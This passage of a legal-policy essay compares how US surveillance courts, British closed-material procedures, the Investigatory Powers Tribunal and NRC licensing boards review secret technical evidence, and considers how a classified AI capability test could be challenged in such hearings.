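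The officials who briefed the court may not have understood the system. After an earlier problem with its bulk collection of phone records, the NSA reported in 2009 that no single person had a complete technical understanding of how that system was built. The same could easily happen with AI evidence if a company's lawyers or policy staff describe a testing system that only its engineers know in detail. A reviewer would then need to question the engineers rather than request more documents from the lawyers.

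### Seventeen errors in the Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI obtained permission to monitor Carter Page, a former foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, whom it suspected of acting as a Russian agent. It renewed the order three times in 2017, and a different judge signed each of the four orders. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, later compared the applications with the FBI's own files. In December 2019 he reported 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

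The applications left out that the CIA had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013, and that he had told the agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. Those facts made part of the FBI's case look less suspicious. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted some of those reports, but the later applications did not mention the contradictions. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email so that it said Page had not been a CIA source, and he later pleaded guilty to a crime for doing so. Horowitz found no evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, but he found its staff's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department then conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at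 least the last two orders.

A judge would not have needed special knowledge of intelligence to see why these facts mattered. Any judge who has tried criminal cases knows that a witness who contradicts the informant is important. To learn of these facts, the judges would have needed both access to the FBI's file and an opposing lawyer with a reason to search it, and they had neither. While preparing the first application, a Justice Department lawyer asked whether Page had worked with another agency, and the FBI agent on the case gave a misleading answer. An opposing lawyer who could only ask questions, without seeing the file, might have received the same answer.

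Horowitz's office then checked 29 other applications that concerned Americans. The FBI could not find the required file of supporting documents for four of them, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of the other 25. The Justice Department eventually reported to the court 209 errors across the 29 applications, but judged only four of the errors material. The Page case was therefore much worse than usual, though the department was judging its own applications when it decided which errors were material.

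Locke Step draws a more hopeful lesson in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a commentary on the surveillance law. Horowitz could count the errors because the FBI had sworn to specific facts on paper, which an auditor could go through line by line. Requiring an application has this real advantage even when only one side appears. But it helps later targets more than the first. Page was under surveillance for almost a year, and the inspector general's report came out more than two years after the surveillance ended.

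### Outside advisers since 2015

In June 2015 Congress gave the court a partial substitute for an opposing party. When a case raises a new or significant question of law, the judge must appoint an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court"), an outside adviser with a security clearance, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. The judge may also appoint one in any other case, including to explain technology. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* now lists ten people. Four have technical backgrounds, including a specialist in digital forensics and the co-founder of a security company. The court added two of the four in 2018 and two in 2021, so none was available to Bates. The two most recent additions to the list, in February 2026, are lawyers.

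Judges usually appoint these advisers only a handful of times a year, according to the judiciary's annual statistics, although the court handles hundreds of applications. The court appointed none for the Page applications, even though the 2015 law was already in force, because they raised familiar legal questions and would have seemed unusual only to someone who knew what the FBI had left out. Even an appointed adviser sees only the application and whatever else the court considers relevant, which would not normally include the FBI's whole file. After Horowitz's report, the court did appoint one of its listed advisers, David Kris, to assess the FBI's plans for preventing such errors.

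The court's outside advisers have had more effect on the yearly review of Section 702. The FBI may search the collected messages for a particular American's name or email address, and Congress had required it to keep a record of such searches. In 2018 the FBI proposed to record its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. The advisers argued that this broke the law, and Judge James Boasberg agreed. The government appealed, but in 2019 the surveillance court's own appeals court upheld his ruling on the record-keeping, and the FBI changed its procedures. In that case the advisers had the relevant documents, and the dispute was about a public rule.

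Congress built on this in 2024 by requiring the court to appoint an adviser for each yearly Section 702 review, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The 2024 Act also sends renewed applications about Americans back to the same judge where practicable, which should help the judge notice when the government's account changes. Neither reform lets an adviser appeal when the court rejects their argument.

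The yearly review in March 2026 again focused on searches for Americans' messages. The court's opinion of 17 March remains secret, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays press reports that the court objected to filters in the agencies' search tools. The filters let an analyst narrow the results of a broad search to one American without the approval, written reason and record the law requires. The court reportedly ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters and authorised another year of collection. Two senators complained in October that the government had missed the legal deadline of 13 September for publishing the opinion or a summary.

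If those reports are right, the court found a technical fault with real consequences for privacy. They also undermine a statistic that the programme's defenders often cite. The inspector general put the FBI's compliance with the rules on searches for Americans at 98.6% for the year to April 2025, and the FBI's director has since claimed more than 99%. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* objects that the agencies did not log the filtered results as searches, so no auditor could count them. The compliance rate could therefore be accurate and still leave out the searches that most needed checking. Compliance has nevertheless improved since a court opinion of April 2022 which, as Locke Step recalls, described more than 278,000 improper searches.

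Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Little changed in practice, because the law lets collection continue until the court's latest yearly approval expires, which is on 17 March 2027 according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The court and its panel of advisers also remain in place because other parts of FISA established them. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the section through the yearly defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

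The main dispute in Congress is whether an agency should need a warrant before it looks for an American's messages. A warrant requirement would give the court many more decisions about individuals, which its judges are well prepared to make. But the judges would still hear only the government's side, and the Page case shows how a one-sided application can mislead a judge.

### The same judges in a removal court

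Congress tried a different arrangement in 1996, when it created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court to decide whether the government could deport suspected foreign terrorists using classified evidence. The government did not file its first application until July 2026, according to the court's *About the Court* page. All five of the court's judges also sit on the surveillance court, as Vladeck (2026) notes in *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case*. The two courts therefore have much the same expertise and differ mainly in who may answer the government.

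A judge first considers the government's sealed application. If the judge grants it, the court holds a public hearing, where the person has a lawyer and the government must show that its case is more likely true than not. The person gets an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, which the judge must find sufficient for preparing a defence. For permanent residents, a security-cleared "special attorney" also reads the classified evidence and disputes its truth in private, but may not discuss it with the client. British courts use special advocates in a similar way. For most other non-citizens, only the judge reads the secret evidence and no one disputes it.

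The first case concerned Nazira Haji Zada, an Afghan woman with permanent residence in Texas, whose son and son-in-law had pleaded guilty over a planned attack on election day in 2024. At a hearing on the government's application on 16 July, Judge Joan Ericksen asked how the alleged conduct fitted the legal provisions the government cited, and she gave its lawyers time to reconsider. According to CBS News' *Afghan woman plans to fight DOJ efforts to deport her*, Haji Zada's lawyer complained on 30 July that the unclassified summary was little more than two paragraphs long and that the government intended to withhold the classified evidence from him as well. Ericksen said she would presume that the defence lawyers could see it, but postponed a final ruling.

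She never had to make that ruling. Her order of 17 August, *In re Matter of Nazira Haji Zada* (2026), set a hearing for 27 August on whether to release Haji Zada from detention, and put off the constitutional challenges until both sides had prepared their arguments. Berger (2026), in *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan*, reported that Haji Zada then conceded that she was an "alien terrorist". JNS's *US Alien Terrorist Removal Court issues first deportation order in 30 years* dates the removal order to 20 August and Haji Zada's deportation to 26 August, the day before the planned hearing.

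The case ended without a full challenge to the classified evidence. The Justice Department announced that the woman had supported the plot, but The New Republic's *DOJ Ejects Green Card Holder Using Alien Terrorist Removal Court* reported that investigators had noted she did not know of her relatives' plans. It also reported that the department had refused to show the classified evidence to her security-cleared lawyers. A special attorney who had read that evidence could have questioned the government about the discrepancy.

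Vladeck thinks the judges' independence makes the court better in some ways than ordinary deportation hearings, whose judges work for the Justice Department. He still wants Congress to abolish or substantially reform the court, because he finds it hard to trust a process that can expel people on evidence they never see, even when its judges are doing their best.

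## British closed hearings: special advocates and technical advisers

Britain has much more experience than the United States of letting security-cleared lawyers argue against secret evidence. In 1997 Parliament created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission to hear deportation appeals that depend on intelligence. These lawyers, called special advocates, represent people who may not see that intelligence themselves. The ordinary civil courts adopted the practice much later, after the country's highest court refused to introduce it without Parliament's authority.

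Bisher Al Rawi and other former prisoners at Guantanamo Bay sued the British security services for alleged complicity in their detention and mistreatment. The government wanted to rely on evidence that only the judge and special advocates would see. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the Supreme Court held that judges could not, on their own authority, adopt such a procedure for an ordinary damages claim. Lord Kerr warned that "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead", so a judge who sees more evidence can reach a worse decision if nobody who knows the facts has a chance to answer it.

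The ruling left the government with public interest immunity, an older rule under which a judge can keep a secret document out of a case, but then neither side may rely on it. Ministers said this forced them to settle claims they could have defended, and they had already settled with Al Rawi and the others in 2010. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Legislative Scrutiny*, was not persuaded that there were many such cases. In a report published by the House of Lords, the committee also regretted that the Home Secretary would not let special advocates see the material said to prove that the law was needed, but Parliament passed it.

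### From application to judgment

The Justice and Security Act 2013 covers civil cases in the higher courts but not criminal trials. Suppose a company challenges a minister's decision to bar its AI model from government networks, and the decision rests on a classified test. The minister, the company or the judge may propose a declaration that the case can use closed material. The judge can make the declaration if a party would otherwise have to make a disclosure that would damage national security, and if the declaration would serve "the fair and effective administration of justice". The minister must already have considered claiming public interest immunity instead.

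The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, then appoints the special advocate. The advocate can talk freely with the company and its lawyers until the government hands over the secret evidence. After that, under the court rules published by the Ministry of Justice, the advocate may discuss the case only with the court and the government's side, unless the government agrees or the judge gives permission. The company can still send written messages through its lawyers, but the advocate can only acknowledge them. An advocate who wants to ask the company a question must apply to the judge, who shows the proposed wording to the government so that it can object.

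The court then holds a closed hearing to decide which documents the company may see. If the judge thinks that disclosing a document would damage national security, the Act requires the judge to let the government withhold it, however useful it would be to the company. The judge must then consider ordering a summary, which also may not contain anything that would damage national security. The government can refuse to hand over a document or summary that the judge has ordered it to provide, but the judge may then forbid it to rely on the material or make it concede a point. Kwoka proposed a similar remedy for American courts.

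The trial has open and closed parts. In the closed part, the special advocate may question witnesses and call evidence. The judge then writes an open judgment and, if some of the reasons are secret, a closed one that goes only to the government and the special advocate. The government sees the open judgment before the company does and has five days to object that it reveals a secret.

### The least that the excluded party must learn

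In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. Following the European Court of Human Rights, it held that suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. The government could keep its sources and much of the detail secret. But if the suspects saw only general assertions and the case against them rested decisively on closed evidence, the hearing was unfair, however convincing that evidence looked. A judge cannot be sure that a suspect has no answer to the evidence without hearing from the suspect, which weakens the government's argument that disclosure was unnecessary where it could make no difference to the result.

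This minimum does not apply to every case. In 2011 the Supreme Court declined to extend it to an employment claim by an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. Counsel's *CF v Ministry of Defence and others* reports a damages claim under the 2013 Act in which the High Court weighed the competing interests and refused to order any further disclosure or summary. A company challenging a ban on its model could not count on better treatment, because it would be risking money and reputation, not liberty.

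The content of a summary would matter a great deal to such a company. It could say little in reply to a summary stating only that its model "helps with cyberattacks". If the summary also gave the version the government tested, the number of people who took part and the sort of task they attempted, the company could run a similar test itself, whereas a terrorism suspect has no equivalent way to check an informant's story.

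### The British argument for deference

British judges give weight to the minister's view of the danger even when a special advocate has contested the evidence. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), the government wanted to deport a Pakistani imam in Oldham for allegedly supporting Islamist militants in Kashmir. Lord Hoffmann said judges should show restraint because ministers have special information and expertise, and because decisions that could have grave results for the public need the legitimacy that comes from answering to voters.

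Access and expertise can address the first reason but not the second. The immigration commission's panels usually include a member with experience of national security work, and they read the secret evidence. In the Supreme Court's decision in *R (Begum) v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2021), Lord Reed held that the minister's assessment deserved respect despite that experience. The case concerned Shamima Begum, who had left London at 15 to join Islamic State in Syria and later lost her British citizenship. The Court of Appeal had thought the authorities could manage any danger by arresting her on her return. Lord Reed objected that the Court of Appeal had made its own security assessment without supporting evidence.

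Both rulings leave a court several ways to intervene. Lord Hoffmann said that evidence must establish the facts behind the minister's opinion, and that a court can reject an opinion no reasonable minister could hold. He also said that some questions, such as whether a deported person would face torture, are not for the minister to decide. In *Begum*, Lord Reed added that the commission can set a decision aside if the minister ignored something relevant or took a view of the evidence that nobody could reasonably hold.

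Singh and Johnson (2025), summarising the current rule in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, noted that a court may also intervene when a decision contains "a serious logical or methodological error". This gives a court a good basis for reviewing evidence from AI tests. A minister can expect deference when predicting whether a hostile state would misuse a model. But if the testers gave their best-trained volunteers the model and everyone else a search engine, the comparison is unsound, and a minister's democratic mandate does not correct that. Whether the court notices the error, however, depends on who is in the closed hearing.

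### The special advocates' complaints

Special advocates have been among the sharpest critics of the system they work in. When the government consulted on its plans in 2011, they said their main difficulties were the ban on talking to the client, late disclosure by the government, and the lack of a practical way to call evidence. The rules of 2013 let them call witnesses, but they will struggle to find any because they may not describe the case to anyone. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, goes further and calls the procedure inherently unfair because it departs from the tradition of open, adversarial trials.

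The Act required a review of its first five years, which ended in June 2018. The government appointed a retired High Court judge, Sir Duncan Ouseley, to carry it out, but not until February 2021. His *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (Ministry of Justice, 2022) reached Parliament in November 2022 and made 20 recommendations for improving the procedure. The government had still not responded by April 2024, when 25 special advocates, 16 of them King's Counsel, told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects. According to the Law Gazette, one of their main complaints was a shortage of support staff and training.

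The UK government responded the following month, just before Parliament dissolved for an election. It maintained that the procedure properly balances open justice against national security, and cited Ouseley's report in support. It said it was taking forward 16 of his recommendations, though the Law Gazette noted that critics considered some of these pledges only statements of intent. In *Washed-up*, the special advocate Angus McCullough (2024) found the response underwhelming, coming nearly six years after the review fell due.

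More lawyers and better training would help special advocates read large files and find gaps in them, but would not help much with false evidence. MI5, the domestic security service, told three courts that it had to keep an agent's identity secret, without mentioning that it had already revealed that identity to a BBC journalist. Computer Weekly's *Apple IPT appeal against “back door” encryption order is test case* recalls how badly the courts reacted when they found out. The truth emerged because the journalist knew what MI5 had told him, and a special advocate could not have known to ask him. The Carter Page surveillance applications misled American judges in much the same way.

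### Where the technical knowledge sits

Claims about surveillance by the intelligence agencies go to a more specialised body, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which Parliament created in 2000. People can complain to it without proving that anyone spied on them, and the agencies must give it the documents it asks for. Its members are judges and senior lawyers. Instead of a special advocate, it often uses its own barrister, called counsel to the tribunal, and it can ask this barrister to argue from the viewpoint of a party it has excluded. The Attorney General does not choose counsel to the tribunal, which removes one objection to special advocates, but counsel works for the tribunal, not the excluded party.

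The tribunal has no technical members. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 set up a separate Technology Advisory Panel to advise the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the agencies. The panel's scientists advise on how changing technology affects surveillance and how the agencies could intrude less on privacy. Its first chair was the statistician Sir Bernard Silverman. The tribunal can require the commissioner's help, so the panel's advice may reach it indirectly, but the panel does not take part in hearings or question witnesses.

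The Netherlands puts the technical expert among the decision-makers. Since 2018 a three-member review board, known by its Dutch initials as the TIB, has checked ministers' approvals of hacking, interception and other intrusive methods before the intelligence services use them. At least two members must be experienced judges, and the third seat has gone to a technical specialist, the first of whom was Ronald Prins, co-founder of the security company Fox-IT. If the board finds an approval unlawful, the service may not go ahead. A member who has broken into computer networks professionally can notice when a request underestimates the damage an operation might do to other users, which two judges might easily miss.

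This arrangement proved easy to weaken. Prins's successor, the software developer Bert Hubert, resigned in 2022 over a bill that moved some of the technical checking from the board to another oversight body, which would do it during operations. A technical member's advice is also hard for the parties to challenge. They can cross-examine an expert witness, but they don't hear what an expert on the panel tells the other members in private, so they cannot correct a mistake.

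### Apple's challenge to a secret order

The tribunal is now handling a case that centres on a technical dispute. By default, Apple holds the keys to most of the data customers store on iCloud and can decrypt it when the authorities present a warrant. With the optional Advanced Data Protection, only the user holds the key. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that a technical capability notice can order a company to remove such protection. The notice makes the company able to comply with a warrant, but does not itself authorise surveillance. A judge must approve the notice. If the company asks for a review, the government must consult a Technical Advisory Board, whose members come from the communications industry, the police and the intelligence services.

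In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice of this kind. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British users and took the case to the tribunal. The Home Secretary asked for complete secrecy, so that the public would not even know a hearing was taking place. Singh and Johnson, who heard the application, called that "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. They listed the hearing without naming the parties and held it in private on 14 March. Counsel to the tribunal argued on behalf of the press and campaign groups, who were excluded from the hearing.

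In their public judgment of 7 April 2025, Singh and Johnson revealed only that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over her power to issue these notices. They did not confirm that a notice existed, and they gave their detailed reasons in a private judgment. They accepted that they had to follow her view of the danger unless it was irrational or legally flawed, but they still rejected it. The rule from *Rehman* and *Begum* evidently does let judges overrule ministers, although outsiders cannot tell which error the judges found in this case.

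The tribunal then planned a hearing on assumed facts, at which it would suppose the reported order existed and decide in public whether such an order would be lawful. Such a hearing lets a court settle points of law without revealing a secret, but it is less useful for judging a technical effect, which depends on the order's terms. Privacy International, which brought a parallel claim with Liberty and two individuals, complained that it had to maintain a fiction. The tribunal also refused to let WhatsApp intervene. In Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*, Privacy International's lawyer objected that this excluded the world's largest provider of end-to-end encrypted services.

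That hearing never took place. The Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order in September 2025, and the tribunal later dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. Apple filed a second claim in July 2026. The judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) heard argument on 17 September about whether anyone could confirm the notice in public. Everyone attended the open part of the hearing, but the judges excluded the campaign groups from the private part, and both the groups and Apple from the closed part.

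The Home Secretary said in evidence that officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny any notice. She said that leak inquiries into the newspaper reports had identified no government source, but gave no details of the inquiries. The tribunal inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings. It also noted that the government had let Apple brief senior American officials. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the Home Secretary had produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm. On 19 November the judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They gave the Home Secretary's assessment little weight because, according to KBY Technologies' *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (2026), even the closed evidence did not support it.

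The judges did this well, but they needed no knowledge of encryption. They asked whether an official story was plausible and whether a widely reported fact could still be a secret, which are ordinary questions for a court.

The full hearing, which the parties expect in the first half of 2027, will be harder. The contents of the notice remain secret for now, and the tribunal has not said whether the notice is lawful. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public: whether the power covers interception outside the UK, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. Both are mainly about what a statute means.

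Another ground is that the notice interferes disproportionately with human rights. Whether it does depends partly on engineering, because more than 200 security experts, companies and campaign groups have warned that criminals and hostile states could exploit any access that Apple builds for the government. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* reports that the tribunal will hear this ground in private. Apple could bring its engineers, but cryptographers working with the campaign groups would be excluded. The technical case against the notice would come from one company, which knows its system best but also has a business to protect. In any closed session, counsel to the tribunal would have to make that case without Apple's engineers.

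### A secret AI test in a closed hearing

A special advocate could contest parts of an AI test result without a technical adviser, since anyone with the totals can calculate the margin of error, as in the hypothetical trial with 80 novices. The advocate could also find out whether the minister had read the testers' caveats and whether the government had told another court something different.

The company can make the advocate much more effective before the secret evidence arrives. Its scientists could spend a week explaining how such tests go wrong and write a list of questions for the advocate. The advocate would then catch familiar faults, such as cheating in the unaided group.

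It would help less with the answers. Suppose a government witness says that the testers retrained the model to remove its safeguards before measuring what it could do. This may sound thorough to a lawyer, but a machine-learning researcher would ask whether a real attacker could do the same, because people who reach a model only through the company's own servers cannot normally retrain it as they please. If an attacker couldn't, the test may greatly overstate the danger. A researcher reading the transcripts might also see that the graders had given credit for instructions that would fail in practice. The advocate could put either point to the witness, but is unlikely to think of it without help.

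A special advocate without a scientist could mount only a partial challenge, and the rules make it possible but awkward to bring one in. The advocate may call an expert witness, and may ask the judge for permission to discuss the case with a named person. But the government would see what the advocate proposed to say, and so learn in advance how they planned to challenge the evidence. The government also controls the scientist's security clearance, and many of the people who hold clearance work for it, including at the AI Security Institute, its testing body. A standing list of cleared independent scientists, like the technical advisers available to the US surveillance court, would remove much of the delay, and the advocate would no longer have to justify each choice to an opponent. The judge could also appoint an assessor, an expert who helps the court understand the evidence but does not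 argue the excluded party's case.

The scientist might then want to repeat part of the test, which the company has the model and computers to run. The advocate would need the judge's permission to send the company a set of tasks, and the government could object that the tasks would reveal what it is worried about. The judge would need technical advice to decide whether the objection was sound or whether harmless substitute tasks would test the same ability.

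## Nuclear licensing: technical judges and secret safety evidence

A closed hearing works better when a scientist can explain the evidence, and American nuclear law puts scientists among the judges. A company that wants to build a reactor or store its spent fuel needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five commissioners oversee a large technical staff. If somebody objects, an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board usually hears the dispute. Some of the evidence is about how a plant would withstand an attack, and the NRC keeps that part secret.

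### How an objector reaches a licensing board

A board has three members. The federal rule in eCFR's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards* requires one to be qualified to conduct administrative proceedings and the other two to have technical or other qualifications that suit the dispute. The NRC says this ordinarily means a lawyer and two scientists or engineers. The NRC's *Panel Members*, a list from 2008, includes Anthony Baratta, who had published on reactor physics and cooling and held two patents. A judge with that background can ask why a company's calculation leaves out a particular failure, which a lawyer might not think to do. Board members are NRC employees and the commissioners can overturn their decisions, but the law gives board members some independence.

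To get a hearing, an objector must show standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome, and put forward at least one acceptable "contention". Living near a plant is not enough. Judge Thomas explains in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) that a contention must raise a specific dispute that matters to the licensing decision, with references and expert opinion to support it. Objectors therefore need expertise before they see any secret evidence. They also can't argue that the NRC's rules are too weak, because a board has no power to hear that complaint.

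Admission to the hearing also determines who can later challenge the final licence in court. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* describes a 2025 ruling that only parties the NRC has admitted may do so. An objector the NRC turns away can appeal only against that refusal.

Much of the secret material is unclassified. Safeguards Information is a separate legal category for details of a plant's security, such as the layout of its alarms. Under procedures the NRC adopted in 2008, objectors can ask to read it before they write their contentions, normally within ten days of the notice announcing the case. The staff decide whether the objector is likely to have standing and needs the document. They also check the background of each proposed reader, who must have enough knowledge or training to use the material. Readers promise to keep it secret and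 usually have 25 days to file contentions based on it. An objector who is refused access can ask a judge to review the decision. Classified documents also require a security clearance, and the Commission must find that granting access would not harm national security.

These procedures let an objector's own expert read the file and discuss it with the objector's own cleared lawyer, which the British system of special advocates does not allow. This worked in practice in 2005, when a licensing board held a closed hearing on how to guard plutonium fuel at the Catawba plant in South Carolina. The physicist Edwin Lyman took part as the expert for an environmental group that opposed the plan.

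### Secrecy as a reason not to study an attack

In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, Pacific Gas and Electric applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to store spent fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast, in up to 140 steel and concrete casks on concrete pads. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the NRC to study what a terrorist attack on the casks would do to the surrounding area. It relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their decisions and to tell the public that they have done so.

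The licensing board rejected the contention but referred the question to the commissioners, who in 2003 also refused to consider it. They reasoned that an attack was too remote a consequence of granting a licence, that nobody could calculate its likelihood, that the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public environmental review was the wrong place to discuss security secrets.

In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four arguments. Judge Thomas wrote for the court that the NRC could not reasonably call an attack too speculative to study, because it had made plants prepare for attacks since 1977 and was carrying out a "top to bottom" security review. He said the agency could examine how an attack might happen and what it would release without putting a number on its probability. The NRC's own 1983 proposed policy on severe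 accidents had recommended expert judgment where data were scarce. The group had asked for a study of the range of likely effects, not the worst case.

On secrecy, Thomas relied on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), a case about a Navy site that could store nuclear weapons. The Supreme Court said in that case that an agency may have to study environmental effects even when it cannot publish the results. Thomas concluded that security might justify changing the procedure but did not give the NRC "some kind of NEPA waiver". Even if the NRC had to keep its findings secret, it could not refuse information from the public for that reason. The court sent the matter back to the NRC without finding that the casks were unsafe. It considered the NRC well suited to handle the secrets involved.

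Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) reports that the Third Circuit disagreed with the Diablo Canyon rule when New Jersey wanted the NRC to consider an air attack on the Oyster Creek reactor. The Ninth Circuit applied the rule again in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), which concerned a Navy site in San Diego, and found that the Navy had studied the risk adequately.

### The closed hearing that the NRC refused

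In 2007 the NRC's staff produced a new assessment. They used information from intelligence and law enforcement agencies to select attacks they considered plausible, including a ground assault and the impact of a large aircraft. They estimated how much radioactive material would escape and how the air would disperse it. They concluded that the nearest resident would probably receive a dose well below 5 rem, the yearly limit for an American nuclear worker. The public could read that conclusion, but not the details of the attacks or the estimated releases.

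Mothers for Peace thought the dose was suspiciously small and inferred that the staff had left out one kind of attack. The group feared that an attacker could set fire to the fuel in a cask, along with the zirconium tubes that hold it, and contaminate a wide area. Outside experts had used one published number to find a possible weakness in a secret analysis, but they could not tell whether the staff had overlooked the fire or had good reason to rule it out.

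The commissioners handled the dispute themselves. They made the staff list the documents it had used and the legal grounds for withholding them, and told a presiding officer to check the list. They let the group argue that the assessment had ignored contaminated land and non-fatal illness, and later rejected that argument on its merits. But they refused to show the group the secret documents or hold a closed hearing, because they thought even disclosure under a protective order would bring more risk than benefit.

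The same three judges upheld that refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011). Judge Thomas reasoned that NEPA does not require a hearing and leaves disclosure to the Freedom of Information Act, whose exemptions the group had not disputed. The Atomic Energy Act does provide for a hearing but does not specify its form, so the NRC could choose the form as long as it acted reasonably. Thomas accepted that the group's lawyer and expert might already have suitable clearances, but a clearance did not entitle them to the documents.

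He was less convinced by the NRC's claim that hearing arguments about alternative attacks would be impracticable, since the agency has ways to narrow such disputes. He still accepted that the agency had considered the zirconium fire, because the staff told the commissioners that they knew of the scenario and that it did not change their conclusion. His opinion does not mention any judge reading the secret analysis. The court therefore established that the experts had considered the objection, but did not determine whether their answer was right.

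The NRC had expertise and access, but nobody with a reason to disagree had read the analysis. The NRC's caution was understandable, since every extra reader makes a leak more likely and an attacker could use the details. But the commissioners did not know what the group's expert would have said about the documents when they judged that a closed hearing would bring little benefit. A board with two technical members would have been well placed to judge that expert's criticisms.

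The Ninth Circuit has been stricter about unnecessary secrecy. In a later case described by Perkins Coie, it found that the Navy had violated NEPA by leaving appendices out of a published environmental study, but that the error was harmless.

### Predictions about science and questions of law

The Supreme Court's best-known instruction on reviewing scientific predictions comes from another dispute about nuclear waste. In the 1970s the NRC adopted a table of standard figures for the environmental effects of reactor fuel, so that licensing boards would not have to work them out in each case. The table assumed that long-lived waste would release nothing once it was sealed underground, although no repository for such waste existed. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the assumption and won in the appeals court.

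In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise, at the frontiers of science, a court must generally be "at its most deferential". She also noted that the zero figure served a limited purpose and that the table overestimated some other releases, for example by assuming that all the gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository closed. She added that the NRC had considered and disclosed the uncertainties.

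A court has good reason to defer to an agency that publishes its assumptions, because other scientists can criticise them and the agency has to answer. At Diablo Canyon the most important assumptions were secret, so the same deference would be harder to justify. In 2011 Thomas cited *Baltimore Gas* only for the purposes of NEPA and did not rely on its rule about science.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a different kind of deference. Since the *Chevron* decision of 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may still consider the agency's view. Courts continue to review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially, and Congress can still write a statute that gives the agency discretion.

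Whether NEPA covers terrorist attacks is a question of law, so Thomas gave the NRC less deference on it in 2006 than he would have given on a technical matter. A judge today would have to decide it independently. The closed-hearing case might be decided the same way now, because the Atomic Energy Act leaves the form of the hearing open. Judges would defer to the estimate of 5 rem as much as before. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court repeated O'Connor's phrase and told judges to give agencies substantial deference in environmental reviews. In a dispute about AI, a judge would likewise decide what "supply chain risk" means in a statute, but would normally defer to a well-reasoned finding about what a model can do.

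### A faster and less independent Commission

Courts have more reason to defer to the NRC when its experts are independent and have enough time for their work. Recent changes put both in doubt. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Court exempted only agencies that exercise no executive power. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the bodies likely to lose their independence. President Trump had already dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. The commissioners can overrule a licensing board, so pressure on them could affect a case even if the board's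 members remain independent.

Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, also tells the NRC to work faster, allowing it no more than 18 months to decide on a new reactor. Hearings have often taken years. New hearing rules apply to cases that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, and according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, most of these are expected to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. A board will start the hearing soon after it admits a contention instead of waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) that the rule preserves public participation.

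The NRC kept the boards, and its March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), cites their independence and their legal and technical expertise as reasons. The agency also dropped a plan to make objectors argue the merits of a contention before a board had admitted it. But its staff no longer have to compile a hearing file, and objectors may have to start looking for gaps in a secret analysis before it is complete.

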